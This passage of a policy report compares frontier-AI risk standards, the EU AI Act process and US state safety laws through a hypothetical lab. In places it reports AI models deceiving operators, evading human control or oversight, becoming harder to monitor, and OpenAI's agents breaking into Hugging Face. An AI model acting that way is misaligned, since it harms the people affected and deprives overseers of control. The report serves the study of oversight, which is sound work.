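The margin of safety is the easiest of these to turn into a rule. Suppose Larkfield's limit is an increase of 10 points, and its researchers think their tests could understate the real increase by as much as 4 points. With a 4-point margin, Larkfield would stop at a measured increase of 6.

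NIST's AI RMF had already advised organisations to safely stop developing and deploying any system that poses catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks well enough. But this advice appears in a general discussion of risk. The Berkeley team repeats it under Map 1.5 and Manage 1.1, so managers see it when they set the risk limit and when they decide whether to go ahead.

Managers who chose 50 points because rival labs would soon release something similar would now have to explain why so large an increase did not create a substantial probability of catastrophe, and whose idea of acceptable risk they had used besides their own. They might still write a plausible-sounding answer, because the profile contains no figure for pathogens and specialists disagree about whether anyone can quantify such limits reliably. But an internal critic, or an outside auditor with access to the file, would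 at least have a written answer to challenge.

### Testing a model and deciding whether to proceed

Measure 1.1 concerns choosing methods for measuring risk. For this, Barrett and colleagues rely mainly on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model as a malicious user might. They recommend that red teams look at biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems and self-replication, as well as harms to society such as discrimination.

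Much of the guidance covers how to test a model properly. Testers should examine an early version of the model, before the developer trains it further to behave well, and then the final version. The early tests show what the model can do without safeguards, and the final tests catch anything that the later training introduced. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, testers should also check whether users could undo the safeguards with a little more training. The guidance cites an estimate by Anthropic that experts need more than 100 hours with a model to understand its abilities in one field.

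The team recommends using independent red-teams where appropriate and quotes a warning that shallow tests give false assurance. It also warns developers against ignoring risks that are hard to measure. If Larkfield has no good test for whether its model would deceive its operators, it should record that risk, describe it in words and revisit it later.

Under Manage 1.3, the team suggests increasing the computation used to train frontier models by no more than about three times at each step and testing after each one. Researchers often cannot predict which abilities a larger model will have, so smaller steps give them a chance to notice a dangerous ability while it is still weak.

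Suppose Larkfield's new model needs 27 times the computation of the last one, which raised novices' success by 4 points. Larkfield would first train a model with 3 times the computation, then one with 9 times, then the full model. If the first raised novices' success by 7 points and the second by 13, Larkfield would learn that it had crossed its limit of 10 before it trained the full and most dangerous model. If it trained the full model directly, it would find out only when that model existed and someone could steal it.

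The smaller models add to Larkfield's training costs. If it trained every model from scratch, the two smaller ones would need 12 units of computation on top of the 27 for the final model, an extra 44%. It could avoid most of the added computation by pausing a single training run for tests, although a half-trained model may behave differently from a finished one. The threefold limit is only an example. The team expects some developers to take larger steps, and recommends especially heavy testing when they do.

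All of this informs Manage 1.1, the decision whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST's wording does not specify when to make that decision. The Berkeley team applies it to each major stage or investment, which would certainly include an expensive training run, and has the developer check or update all the other high-priority steps first. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open whether a large training run is a significant change that calls for a new assessment, and the Berkeley team's approach largely settles that question.

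Developers that want to publish their weights get stricter advice, because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. They should first offer the model in a form they control, wait long enough to see whether substantial harm emerges, and publish the weights only when they are confident enough in how they manage the risks. Barrett and colleagues think such confidence would be particularly hard to reach for the most capable models.

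### Trying the profile on released models

Barrett and colleagues tested version 1.0 on four models already in use: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They rated how fully each developer had carried out the steps as high, medium or low, or as "unclear" where they found too little information. They relied entirely on public documents, and acknowledged as limitations that they were outsiders and that they applied the guidance after the models were built, whereas a developer would apply it during development. For version 1.1, they repeated the exercise on newer models.

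The exercise suggests that outsiders can use the profile to grade a company without its cooperation. But the grades partly measure how much a company publishes. OpenAI could only have received "unclear" for a step it carried out in secret, while a company that did the same step badly but described it well might have scored higher.

The broad scale also leaves much to the assessor's judgment. One assessor might rate Larkfield's 50-point limit highly because the company set and published it, while another might rate it low because the limit is so weak. The team studied models that their developers had already released, so the results could not show whether the profile changes anyone's decisions. To learn that, researchers would have to follow a developer that used the profile during training.

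### NIST's profile for generative AI

NIST released its own profile, AI 600-1, on 26 July 2024. It covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or code, and can help any organisation that deals with them. Version 1.1 of the Berkeley profile includes the actions from AI 600-1 that the Berkeley team considered most valuable.

| | NIST AI 600-1 (2024) | Berkeley profile, version 1.1 (2025) |
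|---|---|---|
| Author | A US government agency | A university research team |
| Scope | Organisations that deal with generative AI | Mainly developers of the most capable models, including models for internal use |
| Severe risks | Misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyber abilities | The same, plus manipulation, loss of control and failures across many applications at once |
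| Thresholds | The organisation sets minimum thresholds for approving deployment | The developer sets limits that also reflect society's view of unacceptable risk; about threefold steps in training computation |
| Verification | Regular adversarial tests; feedback from the public | Internal and independent red-teams; independent audits |
| Who updates it | NIST | The Berkeley team |

AI 600-1 is stricter than its age and broad audience might suggest. In the excerpts that Barrett and colleagues reproduce, NIST advises organisations to prepare a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. NIST also widened its definition of such risk to include cases where "large-scale risks could occur", whereas the most serious case in the main framework is that catastrophic risks "are present". A developer that took this literally would have to act on a credible forecast,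 like Larkfield's 25 points, before it had a finished model to test.

NIST's thresholds concern approval for deployment, and many of its suggested actions address the content that systems produce, such as deepfakes and misinformation. The Berkeley team differs mainly in giving far more attention to what happens before a product exists, including training, internal use and the order in which a developer builds larger models.

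Neither document has much on AI agents, which pursue goals by taking actions over many steps. The general-purpose profile covers them in its list of severe harms and in the example under Map 1.5, but the team left a fuller treatment for later. Berkeley published a separate profile for agentic AI in February 2026. This was a sensible choice of subject because companies were by then using their models as agents far more than when the team finished version 1.1.

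### NIST's revision and its work on frontier models

NIST is revising the AI RMF itself. As of August 2026, it described the new version as in progress and had announced no date for it. The updated online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) attributes some of the changes to the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025, which instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

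These deletions could create work for the Berkeley team, though they have little to do with pathogens or stolen models. One of the 19 categories, Govern 3, is about diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce. If NIST deletes or renumbers it, every profile and comparison that follows the current numbering will need changes. The team also recommends actions on misinformation that it took from AI 600-1, and would have to decide whether to keep them without NIST's support.

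NIST is planning another profile of the framework, this one for operators of critical infrastructure rather than developers of frontier models. In April 2026 it released a concept note on AI in critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems (Sheh and Stanley, 2026). ANSI (2026) gives the example of an AI system that keeps working at a reduced level in bad conditions and alerts its human supervisors. NIST has invited outsiders to join a group that will help shape the text. A power company could eventually use the profile to decide what to demand from an AI supplier, which would give frontier developers an indirect reason to read it.

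NIST does most of its work on frontier models elsewhere, and under new names. NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed the agency to use the term "super intelligence", or SI. CAISI, the centre that tests models with developers, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include writing security guidelines, helping industry develop voluntary standards and leading evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks.

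CAISSI's newest draft guidance covers uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using an AI system. Larkfield's 25 points are an estimate of uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which CAISSI published on 24 November 2026, announced the draft. The public can comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST. An agreed method would let an auditor compare Larkfield's result with those of other developers, and would make it harder for Larkfield to get a low number by choosing an easy test. The method would not by itself determine how much uplift Larkfield should accept.

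NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026) offers voluntary guidance to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The guidance builds partly on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. NIST is also developing a profile on the cybersecurity of AI based on the same framework, according to its *Cyber SI Profile*. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) mentions possible new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents.

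NIST is therefore producing several of the parts a frontier profile of the AI RMF would need, but it has not announced one. A developer that wants a single document covering governance, limits, testing and the decision to proceed still has to use Berkeley's profile.

### Certificates, mandates and upkeep

Because the profile contains only recommendations, it offers no certificate, and a developer can claim to follow it without anyone checking. A developer can address this by making the profile part of its own rules. If Larkfield wrote the nine steps into a management system certified to ISO/IEC 42001, its auditors could report a nonconformity whenever staff skipped one. This would work well for definite instructions, such as testing both an early and a final version of each model, but badly for the advice to publish weights only with "a sufficient level of confidence", because the company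 would decide what was sufficient. Larkfield could also drop a step from its rules if it became inconvenient.

The team's lack of a mandate is harder to overcome. No legislature or standards body appointed it, and no national members voted on its text. Barrett and colleagues described standards development as "just a first step" and called for mandatory standards and regulators empowered to enforce them. They cited the upheaval in OpenAI's leadership in late 2023 as a sign that voluntary commitments are fragile when they depend on particular executives' support. Their own profile has the same weakness. NIST could give it some authority by adopting parts of it, as the Berkeley team has done with NIST's AI 600-1, but NIST's guidance is also voluntary.

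Supporters of profiles reply that a small team can revise one every year, while an international committee needs several years and many votes. The record so far only partly supports this. The Berkeley team planned annual updates, and CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* described version 1.1 as the first, but almost two years later it still appears to be the latest. A university team has no duty to continue updating a profile when its members move on or its funding ends.

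Parts of version 1.1 went out of date almost immediately. The team published it in January 2025, and it describes reporting duties for developers under Executive Order 14110, which the US president revoked on the 20th of that month. Its examples of frontier models are from August 2024. The team expected its lists of tests to date and advised readers to replace any that became obsolete. A developer could still follow the nine steps today.

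Writing a profile costs little compared with creating a new standard and a new body of certifiers, but following one can be expensive. Barrett and colleagues expect minimal costs for companies that build applications on other companies' models, and accept that the main expense falls on the original developers. For Larkfield, smaller steps in training would mean more computation, and a decision to stop could mean losing customers to a rival, which would be free to ignore the profile because it is voluntary.

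Legislators and customers could provide some by citing the profile in a law or contract. Some US state laws already refer to national and international standards, but a university team's profile may not qualify as either, so a NIST profile would fit these laws more easily. Contracts aren't restricted in this way, so a bank could require its AI supplier to carry out the nine steps and let an auditor check the records. If the contract named version 1.1, the supplier would know its duties, but they would become outdated. Naming the latest version instead would let a few researchers at Berkeley change those duties without the supplier's consent, or leave them unchanged for years by not revising the text.

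## Giving standards legal effect in the European Union

European Union officials request a standard, examine the finished text and, if they approve it, list that edition in the *Official Journal*, where the EU publishes its laws. Authorities then presume that a company following the listed edition meets the matching legal duties. A revised edition has no such effect until officials approve it too, so the standard's writers cannot change companies' legal duties on their own.

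Supporters of this approach think a standard matters once a law attaches consequences to it and a public authority can reject it. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, uses the procedure for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams. The EU relies for now on a code of practice for the general-purpose models that frontier developers train.

### From request to presumption

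The European Commission, the EU's executive, starts the process with a standardisation request. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and quality management. It amended the request in 2025, after legislators had adopted the Act. The two bodies gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they set up in 2021, whose experts come from national standards bodies. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, the Commission said that seven of its officials follow the committee's work and advise on the law, but do not vote or write the text.

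When a draft is ready, anyone can comment on it in a public enquiry, and the national members then vote. The Commission checks the result against the Act and its own request. Its checklist includes whether the text is clear enough to prevent arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce the tests. If the Commission is satisfied, it lists the standard. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. If a maker of exam-marking software follows a listed standard on accuracy, an inspector who thinks the software breaks the Act has to prove it.

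The European Parliament or a member state can object that a listed standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the listing. The Act also allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" where standards are inadequate, although in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

The European Commission prefers international standards where they fit. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, by the Commission's in-house Joint Research Centre, found that the international standards under consideration already covered part of the AI Act. The Commission assessed the management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001 against Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and ruled it unsuitable because of "foundational differences"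 over what risk means and what the management system is for.

The JRC's 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains the objection. International AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose the exam software misreads the handwriting of the 2 in every 100 pupils who have a motor disability. The company might expect a few complaints and some refunds, and accept that. Under the Act, the company has to reduce the risk of harm to those pupils, however little that harm costs the company.

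The contrast is less sharp than the Commission's wording suggests. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 also covers effects on individuals and societies, and the JRC thought some of the standard's clauses were worth reusing. But the company decides how much weight to give those effects, as the hypothetical lab Larkfield did with its 50-point limit. The Act restricts that freedom by specifying whose interests the system has to protect.

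The JRC also wanted standards to cover each product from conception to use by customers, and to contain verifiable requirements. Documents that offer only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity, so ISO/IEC 23894 is not enough on its own. But the JRC expected that providers would often choose their own accuracy thresholds, rather than have a committee fix them for every kind of system. The standard should require providers to show that their choice is appropriate.

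### The new quality standard and the new deadlines

According to a newsletter from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024), JTC 21 turned down joint work with ISO and IEC on risk management and trustworthiness, citing the "specificities of the European context", and started its own quality-management standard. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), defines terms from the AI Act alongside the usual management-system vocabulary. One annex covers consulting people about fundamental rights. Another maps the draft to ISO/IEC 42001, so that a company already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can see which procedures it can reuse.

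EN 18286 reached public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh's *prEN 18286*, and the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh's *EN 18286* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it was adopted on 12 July and took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. The Commission announced the listing on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported. Providers of high-risk systems that follow EN 18286:2026 can now rely on the presumption of conformity for the duties it covers. The standard covers only quality management, one of the ten subjects in the Commission's request.

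The work took much longer than the Commission planned. The JRC blamed difficulty agreeing on which new standards to write and what each should cover, which had tested "the limits of decision-making processes" in the committees. The experts had also started work before legislators settled the text of the Act. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

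The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Legislators postponed them in the "digital omnibus", a law that amends the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons. According to the law firm Garrigues, the omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, reported that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

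Under the old timetable, EN 18286 would have arrived about ten weeks after companies needed it. Legislators could have let the duties apply on the original date and left companies to work out what compliance meant. They postponed the duties instead, so a committee's delays also delayed legal protection for people affected by high-risk systems. A country that copies the European approach would face the same choice whenever its standards ran late.

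### Who settles questions of rights

*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the AI Act borrows its method from product-safety law, but the Act also protects fundamental rights. Engineers can reasonably agree on how much heat a plug must withstand, but it is much less obvious that they should decide how many more marking errors disabled pupils may suffer than others. In *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the European Ombudsman accepted that CEN and CENELEC, both private organisations, would have to make "broader discretionary choices" of this kind.

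The inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. By its count, 55% of 143 members of JTC 21 represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from academia and 9% represented civil society (*Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*). The European Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

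The two counts classify people differently. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants as industry, while a self-employed consultant could have answered the questionnaire as an independent. Outsiders cannot easily check the counts, because the questionnaire results are on a restricted platform and the committee's membership list does not show who employs each expert. The Commission said it had no official figures.

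The Commission argued that the committee needs industry's technical knowledge, and that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups would exclude AI providers entirely. It also pointed out that an association of small businesses, not a large technology company, leads the working group on risk and quality management. The EU funds consumer, trade-union and environmental organisations to take part in standards work, though they still complain about the time and money this takes.

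Its strongest answer is that the committee does not make the final decision. The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that the Commission will turn down a widely used standard. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the decision that closed the inquiry on 25 November, found no maladministration and called the Commission's review of the standards meaningful. But the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press for more openness. Her earlier letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), noted that the public lacked access to the committee's agendas and minutes.

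The Commission's power to reject a standard is also weaker than the committee's power to write it. The Commission says that it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. If a committee chose the more lenient of two defensible limits on marking errors, the Commission would have little reason to refuse the standard. If it did refuse, it would have to wait for another draft or write its own as the legal deadline approached.

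### The separate rules for general-purpose models

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the omnibus did not postpone them. These models can perform many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their products. Article 53 covers almost every provider of such a model. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

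Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations is in this category. Providers must evaluate these models, including by red-teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against theft and attack. Larkfield's new model would almost certainly be in this category.

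Under Article 56, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, arranges for codes of practice that explain how to meet both sets of duties. A provider can rely on an approved code until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

Neither of the Commission's requests covers these duties. The Act allows the Commission to ask for a standard on general-purpose models, but its 2023 request left them out, and it describes the 2025 version as covering high-risk systems. A frontier developer can use EN 18286 if it sells a high-risk product of its own, but the standard gives it no presumption of conformity with Article 55. The other high-risk standards may affect frontier developers indirectly. The JRC wants these standards to work for products that contain general-purpose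 models, so the maker of exam software built on Larkfield's model may have to ask Larkfield for test results and documentation.

The code of practice could therefore remain in place for years. It gives companies less legal protection than a standard would because, according to the European Commission, only harmonised standards carry the presumption of conformity. This may benefit the public, since if a committee wrote a weak standard for frontier models and the Commission listed it, the AI Office would have to overcome a presumption in the developer's favour. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the present code after consulting companies, academics and civil society. CEN and CENELEC would draft a standard, so the dispute over who sits on their committees would extend to the rules for frontier models.

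### The Code of Practice as a risk process

The experts published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright deal with Article 53 of the AI Act. The Safety and Security chapter deals with Article 55 and follows much the same order as ISO 31000.

| Stage | What a signatory commits to do | What Larkfield might do |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office | Specify when it will test during training and which results would stop it |
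| Identification | Consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and look for other systemic risks | Describe how a novice could use the model to grow a virus |
| Analysis | Evaluate the model, gather other evidence, and estimate how likely and severe the harm is | Compare novices who have the model with novices who do not |
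| Acceptance | Set measurable risk tiers and a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable | Set a limit of 10 points and stop at a measured 6 |
| Treatment | Add safeguards and protect the model against theft | Filter the model's answers and guard its files |
| Reporting | Send the AI Office a report with the results and the reasons for going ahead | Explain why the remaining risk is acceptable |
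| Updates | Review the framework at least once a year and, with some exceptions, update reports on the most capable models at least every six months | Repeat the tests after improving the model |

The Code closes several of the gaps in ISO/IEC 42001. It lists biological weapons, as the Berkeley profile does, and it covers training, since signatories agree to run lighter tests at set points during a model's development. However, its duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so it is less clear how far they cover a model that Larkfield keeps for its own researchers.

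The Code also makes it harder to confine responsibility to one product team. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a provider must assign: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people assigned these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the provider's management bodies must oversee this.

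The Code does not set a figure for acceptable risk, so Larkfield could still propose a limit of 50 points. But its managers would have to justify that limit to the AI Office, which, unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, can reject it as too lenient.

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is understandable in a young field, but developers could use it routinely if few evaluators qualify.

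Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, and no Chinese developer was on the list. Providers that refuse to sign still have the same duties, and they may be judged by much the same standard. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office expects providers to sign or to comply with the three chapters another way. Mätzler's firm represents providers in the EU and deals with the AI Office on their behalf.

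### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

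The powers took effect a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the Code, a signatory must make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Gao [高], 2026).

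The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler adds that the office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including their number and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

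These are early steps, and all of them depend on what companies choose to disclose or whistleblowers reveal. In an open letter, three European AI policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the Commission to go further if necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Uuk reports that the signatories also want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and evaluation results, because the most demanding duties rest on self-declarations. The AI Office could reject Larkfield's 50-point limit from its report alone. But if Larkfield reported an increase of 6 points when the true figure was 25, the AI Office would need its own testers, or outside ones it trusted, to find out.

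## Requiring disclosure and audits by US state law

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have avoided waiting for official standards by letting each large developer choose its own. The developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the company uses existing standards. State officials do not approve the framework in advance, but they can penalise a developer that breaks it.

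California's legislators argued for this approach in the findings at the start of SB 53, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. They found that publishing such frameworks was already an industry best practice among major developers, but that some reported too little or too inconsistently to protect the public, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A law could make this practice mandatory without waiting for a committee to write a standard. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, without a delay like the European Union's.

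### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", defined as those that each had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates.

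These companies must have a framework for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The hypothetical lab Larkfield would have to consider the weapons risk.

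The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. The first, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Legislators did not name any standards or specify how closely a developer must follow the ones it chooses.

| Larkfield's sentence | Type of claim | What an outsider could check |
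|---|---|---|
| "Our management system for training and release conforms to ISO/IEC 42001." | Conformity | Each requirement of the standard, and the scope of any certificate |
| "Our risk process is aligned with the NIST AI RMF." | Alignment | Whether the process resembles NIST's four functions, with no agreed test of how close is close enough |
| "We consider ISO 31000 and other relevant standards when we revise this framework." | Consideration | Whether anyone kept a record of having considered them |

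Each sentence describes an approach, so each could plausibly satisfy the clause, but they differ in legal risk. California can penalise a developer that fails to comply with its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. If Larkfield claimed conformity but had skipped its internal audits, the state would have grounds to seek a penalty. It would be very hard for the state to prove that Larkfield had not considered ISO 31000. Larkfield's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer the third sentence, although it is the least informative to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI would take on little extra risk by claiming conformity for the activities that their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover.

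The phrase "industry-consensus best practices" has a similar weakness. Only a handful of companies train models this large, so a precaution they all skip is unlikely to count as a consensus practice, even if it is sensible.

SB 53 is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 about internal use. Larkfield's framework must cover catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Larkfield must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. Developers must explain how they review risks before they deploy a model or use it extensively themselves, but this requirement does not mention a review before a large training run.

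### Holding Larkfield to its own limit

The ten subjects also include the thresholds a developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Suppose Larkfield promises in its framework not to release a model that raises novices' success rate at growing a virus by more than 10 percentage points. If it released the new model after measuring a 25-point increase, it would violate its framework, and California's attorney general could seek a penalty. The same release would comply if the published limit were 50 points.

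Larkfield would at least have to defend its limit of 50 in public. Biologists could criticise it and customers could compare it with other developers' limits. When it released the model, Larkfield would also have to publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It could redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but would generally have to describe and justify the redactions.

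A developer can also change its limit. Under SB 53, it has 30 days to publish and justify a material change to its framework. Larkfield's managers could apparently raise the limit from 10 points to 50, release the model the next day, and explain the change several weeks later. The rule makes it harder to weaken a promise quietly, but the explanation may come too late to influence the release.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% in the EU. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit would bring unwelcome publicity, but the penalty alone would hardly deter a company that expected to earn billions from a release.

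The Attorney General also has to learn of a violation before enforcing the Act. SB 53 requires developers to report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and protects employees who work on such incidents if they report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the Act. A skipped test that had not yet led to an incident might come to light only if an employee reported it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should go further than SB 53 by letting agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. These could include minimum safety measures drawn from the industry's own commitments. The group's objection applies to Larkfield's limit of 50, since California has no minimum standard to compare it with. The group preferred New York's RAISE Act as it then stood, because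 it would have required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks.

### New York's amended RAISE Act

New York soon dropped that bar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that legislators replaced much of the text with California's, including the definition of catastrophic risk, the thresholds for computation and revenue, and the contents of the framework. They also removed the requirement to hire an independent auditor every year.

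The clause on standards differs slightly from California's. The text published by the New York State Senate requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the incorporation of standards. Under this wording, Larkfield would find it harder to defend its sentence about considering ISO 31000, because the sentence gives no detail about what the company did.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will supervise developers from 1 January 2027. Unlike its Californian counterpart, it can write rules, and Cooley notes that the office may consider further reporting or publication requirements. It might, for example, require each developer to list the standards it uses and state whether it conforms to them. This would make frameworks much easier to compare without New York having to choose a standard.

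### Illinois's yearly audit

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030 to check whether a developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). Legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*.

Illinois requires a yearly audit under SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the details, but it is the engrossed text, which legislators passed at an earlier stage. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level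 Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes the signed law and gives the same revenue threshold, audit date and penalties.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Large developers covered | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | The same |
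| Description of standards | How the developer "approaches" them | "In detail", how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
| Independent audit | None required | None required | Every year |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

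The Illinois auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that covers frameworks and transparency reports. That section requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so the auditor has to check whether the developer met its own commitments as well as the statutory duties. The required audit does not cover the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

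Afterwards the auditor writes a report stating whether the developer has substantially complied. The report must describe any material deviations, explain why they happened and recommend improvements to the developer's compliance processes. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have been given responsibility for the framework and enough power to carry it out. The lead auditor signs the report, which names everyone who worked on it and explains their methods and any conflicts of interest.

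Suppose Larkfield promises in its framework to run a virus-growing test before every release, but runs it on only four of the five models it releases in 2028. The auditor would compare the release records with the test records and report that the fifth model wasn't tested. The attorney general could then use the report to seek a penalty. Under SB 53 alone, nobody outside the company would have a duty to look for the missing test.

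The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment cannot depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The Act does not name these standards or specify whether an auditor that also sells advice to the developer has a financial interest in it.

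The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including the unredacted versions of published documents. Larkfield may require auditors to read sensitive files on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make sense for files that describe how to grow a virus, but they could make it harder for auditors to document their findings. The Act does not expressly give auditors a right to run their own tests on the model.

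### What the Illinois audit can miss

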